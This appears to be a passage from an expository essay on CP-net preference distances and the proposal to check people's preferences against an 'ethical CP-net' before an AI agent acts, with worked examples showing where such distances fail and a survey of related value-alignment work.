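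However, the count leaves out most of the order. With nine features, only 2,304 of the 130,816 pairs, less than 2%, differ in a single feature. The count also doesn't reflect the greater importance a CP-net gives to parents. In the soup-and-wine dinner, suppose one guest reverses the diner's preference about soup and another reverses both of her preferences about wine. Each guest disagrees with the diner on two of the four one-feature pairs, but the exact distance from the diner is 0.667 for the first guest and 0.333 for the second.

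Combining preferences is easier because each feature's table can be handled separately, but the best common table may be far larger than the tables it combines. Suppose a decision has 20 features, and 19 people each let their preference about the last feature depend on a different one of the others. Their tables for that feature have 38 entries in total, but the best common table depends on all 19 other features and needs 524,288 entries.

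A simple way to keep the result small is to adopt the table of the group member who disagrees least with the rest. In general, this guarantees only that the total disagreement is less than twice the minimum. Ali and colleagues proved in 2025 that the factor for this method is 4/3 if each feature has at most one parent.

An example with three guests choosing a wine shows that the limit of 4/3 can be reached. One wants white with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Another wants white with a fish main course and red with meat. The third always wants white. Following the majority for each of the four possible meals means serving white except with vegetable soup and meat, which gives three disagreements in total. Adopting any one guest's preference table gives four. It is still not known whether a fast method can always stay within 4/3 of the minimum when features have several parents.

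## Can a small distance show that a decision is ethically acceptable?

### From ranking preferences to measuring a distance

The idea of checking preferences against an ordering of outcomes set by ethics or law goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. He argued in 1974 that morality requires judging between preferences as well as between actions. A smoker may prefer to smoke and still think it would be better to prefer not to. Sen called a ranking of preference rankings a meta-ranking.

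In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) looked for a version that a computer could use. They proposed writing the moral code as a reference "moral CP-net" and ranking other CP-nets by their distance from it, but no suitable distance existed. The one earlier proposal they cite ignored all pairs of outcomes that a CP-net ranks only through a chain of flips.

Loreggia, Rossi and Venable also considered training a model on dilemmas and their solutions. It might be impossible to explain why such a model rated one action as more ethical than another, and its ratings would depend on training data that could be biased or too narrow. A CP-net makes ethical principles explicit, allows them to depend on context and doesn't require numbers. But they admit that CP-nets can't represent every ordering, and warn that comparing two options may take too long for an agent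 that has to choose quickly between two catastrophes.

Ranking by distance is narrower than the meta-ranking Sen had in mind, which can place every driver who won't brake for animals below every driver who will. Ranking by exact distance can't do this, because the distance gives no feature a special moral weight. In the earlier example, the driver who disagrees with the community only about braking is at distance 0.375 from it, and so is a driver who brakes for animals but prefers side streets to the main road.

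### Accept, or look for a compromise

The clearest account of the proposed check comes from Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*. By "ethically bounded" they mean that a system is free to find its own way to a goal, but only within limits set by ethical principles. The check works as follows:

1. Write the person's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical priorities as another.
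2. Measure the distance between them, using a fast approximation.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, let the agent decide by the person's preferences.
4. Otherwise, go through the person's ordering until a decision turns up that is a satisfactory compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between decisions, determines what counts as satisfactory.

In 2018, Loreggia and colleagues gave the example of a hiring committee whose preferences among candidates should be measured against laws and guidelines on diversity. In their 2019 paper on metric learning, they describe a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and is willing to run over small animals. They say that the priorities should override the preferences whenever the two conflict. But when the distance is below the procedure's first threshold, the decision follows the preferences even if they conflict with the priorities.

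The second threshold limits the distance between two decisions, but Rossi and Mattei don't define that distance. Student notes on a 2021 lecture by Loreggia, cartabinaria's *Value Alignment*, add only that the compromise must be close enough to the best ethical decision. Suppose the distance is the number of features on which two decisions differ, and the driver who won't brake for animals has failed the first check. His favourite outcome differs from the community's in that one feature. If the second threshold allows one difference, the search stops immediately and returns the decision that the community objects to. If it allows none, the search can return only the community's favourite, which isn't a compromise.

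There is little published evidence on how well the procedure works. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), the conference paper that presented it, is one page long. A different abstract of the paper, which Loreggia lists at the University of Brescia, mentions an experiment and says that the quality of decisions, judged by the person's own preferences, "does not significantly degrade" when they conform to the ethical principles. The 2019 paper repeats the claim almost word for word and cites a book chapter by the same four authors, *Value Alignment via Tractable Preference Distance*. Neither the abstract nor the 2019 paper gives figures. The claim is about how much the person gives up by conforming, and it doesn't show whether the resulting decisions are ethical.

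### Close orderings, different decisions

A small distance can't ensure that an AI system's decisions align with ethical priorities, although *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, a later chapter by the same researchers, proposes measuring the distance for this purpose.

A car journey might have ten independent features, including the route, the music, the temperature and whether to stop for pedestrians. If a passenger's CP-net differs from the ethical one only on stopping for pedestrians, I-CPD is 0.1. If that feature also comes last in the shared order, O-CPD is 1/1,023, or about 0.001, and almost any threshold would accept the passenger's preferences. The car then carries out the passenger's favourite outcome, which differs from the ethical favourite only in not stopping for pedestrians.

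The exact distance is larger, at 0.255 for p = 0.5, but it doesn't give the preference about pedestrians any extra weight either. When no feature depends on another, both the exact distance and I-CPD depend only on how many preferences differ, not which ones. A passenger who stops for pedestrians but wants different music also has a distance of 0.255. A threshold on either measure therefore limits only the number of disagreements. Ruling out every passenger who wouldn't stop for pedestrians would require a threshold of zero, which would also rule out those who only want different music.

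The check can also reject people who would do exactly what the priorities recommend. In the soup-and-wine example, the diner and the guest who wants white wine with either soup have the same favourite dinner. Yet the exact distance between them is 0.25, about the same as the passenger's distance from the ethical CP-net, and their I-CPD distance (0.167) is larger than the passenger's.

These failures occur because the distance adds up disagreements over all pairs of outcomes, while the agent acts on a single outcome. A small distance would be more informative if the agent had to choose between two outcomes picked at random. A low O-CPD, for instance, would then mean that the two complete rankings rarely lead to different choices, though those rare disagreements could still be serious.

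### Possible repairs

Because stopping for pedestrians comes last in the shared order, it affects the ethical ranking only when two journeys are otherwise the same. An obvious remedy is to put the ethical features first. Suppose that three of the ten features are ethical and don't depend on one another. If they come first, any disagreement about them makes O-CPD at least 128/1,023, while disagreement about all the other features together adds at most 127/1,023. A threshold between these two values accepts exactly those people who share the ethical preferences on all three features. But we could get the same result by comparing three table entries, without computing the distance.

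In a set of slides, Rossi describes merging the moral CP-net with the personal one, which doesn't require a distance between them. The moral order takes priority, and preferences determine the decision only where they are consistent with the ethical theory.

Ethical features can't always come first, because the shared order has to place every feature after its parents. For example, if the right speed is slow past a school and fast on a motorway, the road must come before the speed. If these are the first two of ten features, a driver who merely prefers the other road has an O-CPD of 0.5 from the ethical CP-net, while one who would speed past the school has an O-CPD of only 0.125.

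In 2017, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable discussed hard constraints as another option. An action is permissible if it satisfies every constraint, impermissible if it breaks one, and obligatory if it is the only action that satisfies them all. Constraints that fix the value of a single feature are easy to combine with a CP-net. For example, we can set braking for animals to "yes" and go through the rest of the driver's tables to find his best permitted outcome. If constraints link several features, finding the best feasible outcome is NP-hard in general.

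The agent can also check the decision it is about to take. It can find the person's favourite outcome in a single sweep and compare it with the ethical favourite. Rossi and Mattei's second threshold is such a check, but they apply it only to preferences that have failed the first. Applying it to every decision would stop the passenger's car from ignoring pedestrians, provided the check depends on which features differ. If it depends only on how many differ, a difference about pedestrians again matters no more than one about music. Somebody has to specify which differences matter, because the tables don't contain this information.

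### Who writes the ethical CP-net, and does ethics fit into one?

Rossi and Mattei leave open who should decide on the ethical principles. They point out that these principles differ between cultures and change over time. They add that human values may not suit machines, which are more capable than humans in some respects but lack guilt and empathy. Even a community that agrees on its principles may be unable to write them as the kind of CP-net that the distance compares.

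A rule against discrimination in hiring, for example, requires the committee to be indifferent between a man and a woman who are otherwise equally good candidates. In an ordinary CP-net, each table entry has to rank one above the other. The definition of the exact distance also doesn't cover equally good outcomes.

Other priorities depend on each other. Suppose the road past the school is shorter than the motorway. The community might prefer it for slow drivers but not for fast ones. The better road now depends on the speed, and the right speed still depends on the road. This is a cycle, which the distance does not allow. If the community removes the cycle by always preferring the shorter road, its CP-net ranks speeding past the school above driving fast on the motorway.

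Some of Loreggia's later work extends CP-nets to cover more of ethics and law. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) deals with duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. In its example, a town forbids dogs, but anyone who keeps one anyway must put up a fence, and anyone without a dog must not have a fence. Standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, can't express the duty to put up a fence because it only distinguishes perfect situations from all others, and no perfect situation includes a dog. A CP-net can express it because it also ranks the imperfect situations. From best to worst, the order is neither a dog nor a fence, a fence without a dog, a dog with a fence, and a dog without a fence.

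*How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) describes a town that lets people choose whether to keep a cat and has no rule about bobcats. Modeling this requires indifference between having a cat and not having one, and a missing table entry for bobcats. Ordinary CP-nets don't allow this, so the researchers use generalized CP-nets, whose tables may be incomplete. They note that nobody has yet defined a distance for these nets, but expect that existing measures could compare the preference orders the nets induce. A town could then see which residents deviate from its norms, or adjust the norms to suit the residents.

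Even when the norms can be written as an ordinary CP-net, the distance can be a misleading guide to what people will do. One resident in the 2022 paper, Bob, loves dogs but agrees that a dog needs a fence. If we consider only dogs and fences, and assume that Bob wants no fence without a dog, his exact distance from the norms is 0.667. A neighbour who wants neither dogs nor fences is at 0.25. But if both end up with a dog, Bob will put up the fence the norms require, and his neighbour won't.

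People also make exceptions to rules. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people accept jumping a queue. Their intuition was that a customer in a deli may go to the front for a glass of tap water but not for a soda, even if both cause the same delay. They gave 407 people short stories set in a deli, at an airport or outside a bathroom, and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks.

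An ordinary CP-net has no separate place for circumstances that nobody chooses, such as where the queue is and why someone wants to jump it. Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and their colleagues therefore extended it to a SEP-net (scenario, evaluation and preference network). A SEP-net takes the situation as given, estimates things such as the delay and the benefit to the person who jumps the queue, and then uses a CP-net to reach a judgement.

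In Awad and colleagues' results, the best SEP-net tied for first place with XGBoost, a widely used machine learning method. Both predicted 78.7% of the judgements correctly, though the SEP-net took 22 milliseconds to train and XGBoost took 109. In a short summary of the full 2024 study, Awad and colleagues (2025) nevertheless write that their model outperforms standard machine learning methods.

SEP-nets rank outcomes only within a given situation, so a distance between two of them would also need a rule for weighting situations. A more basic issue is that the study, as its authors say, describes what people think is right, as opposed to what is right. If a community built its ethical CP-net from such data, a small distance would show only that someone agrees with prevailing opinion.

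### Are values orderings at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise the widespread practice of defining human values as preferences. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in these standards should help negotiate them. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) likewise reports that philosophers increasingly question whether a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values.

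This criticism applies only partly to the CP-net approach, which keeps ethical priorities separate from what the user wants. Rossi and Loreggia argue that this separation lets different people supply the two and lets designers choose how to combine them. An ethical CP-net could contain the standards for a role, such as that of a driver. But Rossi and Mattei assume that ethical principles define "the same kind of structures as preferences", and the rule against discrimination and the school road show that this assumption can fail.

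A related objection concerns conflicts between values. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that formal objectives, including preference orderings, run into difficulty when several independent goals matter and none can be reduced to the others. A CP-net can leave some of these conflicts open by not ranking the outcomes involved. O-CPD ranks every pair of outcomes, which removes this advantage.

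The approach also requires someone to list the relevant features in advance, which may be feasible for driving or hiring. For general-purpose models, however, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, consider it impossible to list all possible uses and outputs. Language models also don't come with an ordering of outcomes that we could compare with an ethical one. We could ask a model to fill in the tables, but its answers might not match what it does.

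Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) work with opinions people express in their own words, so nobody has to write out an ordering. Software usually compares texts by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the distance between the lists. They point out that standard embeddings measure similarity of meaning, whereas group decisions need a distance that gets smaller the more a person agrees with a text. "Close the city centre to cars" and "keep the city centre open to cars" are similar in meaning, but few people would agree with both.

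Two texts, like the tables of two CP-nets, can differ only slightly on the surface but express very different preferences. A distance between texts can cover subjects for which nobody has listed the features, but it has no table entries to explain why two opinions are far apart. It could also miss the kind of disagreement in the ten-feature example, since someone may agree with almost all of a text and reject the one sentence that matters.
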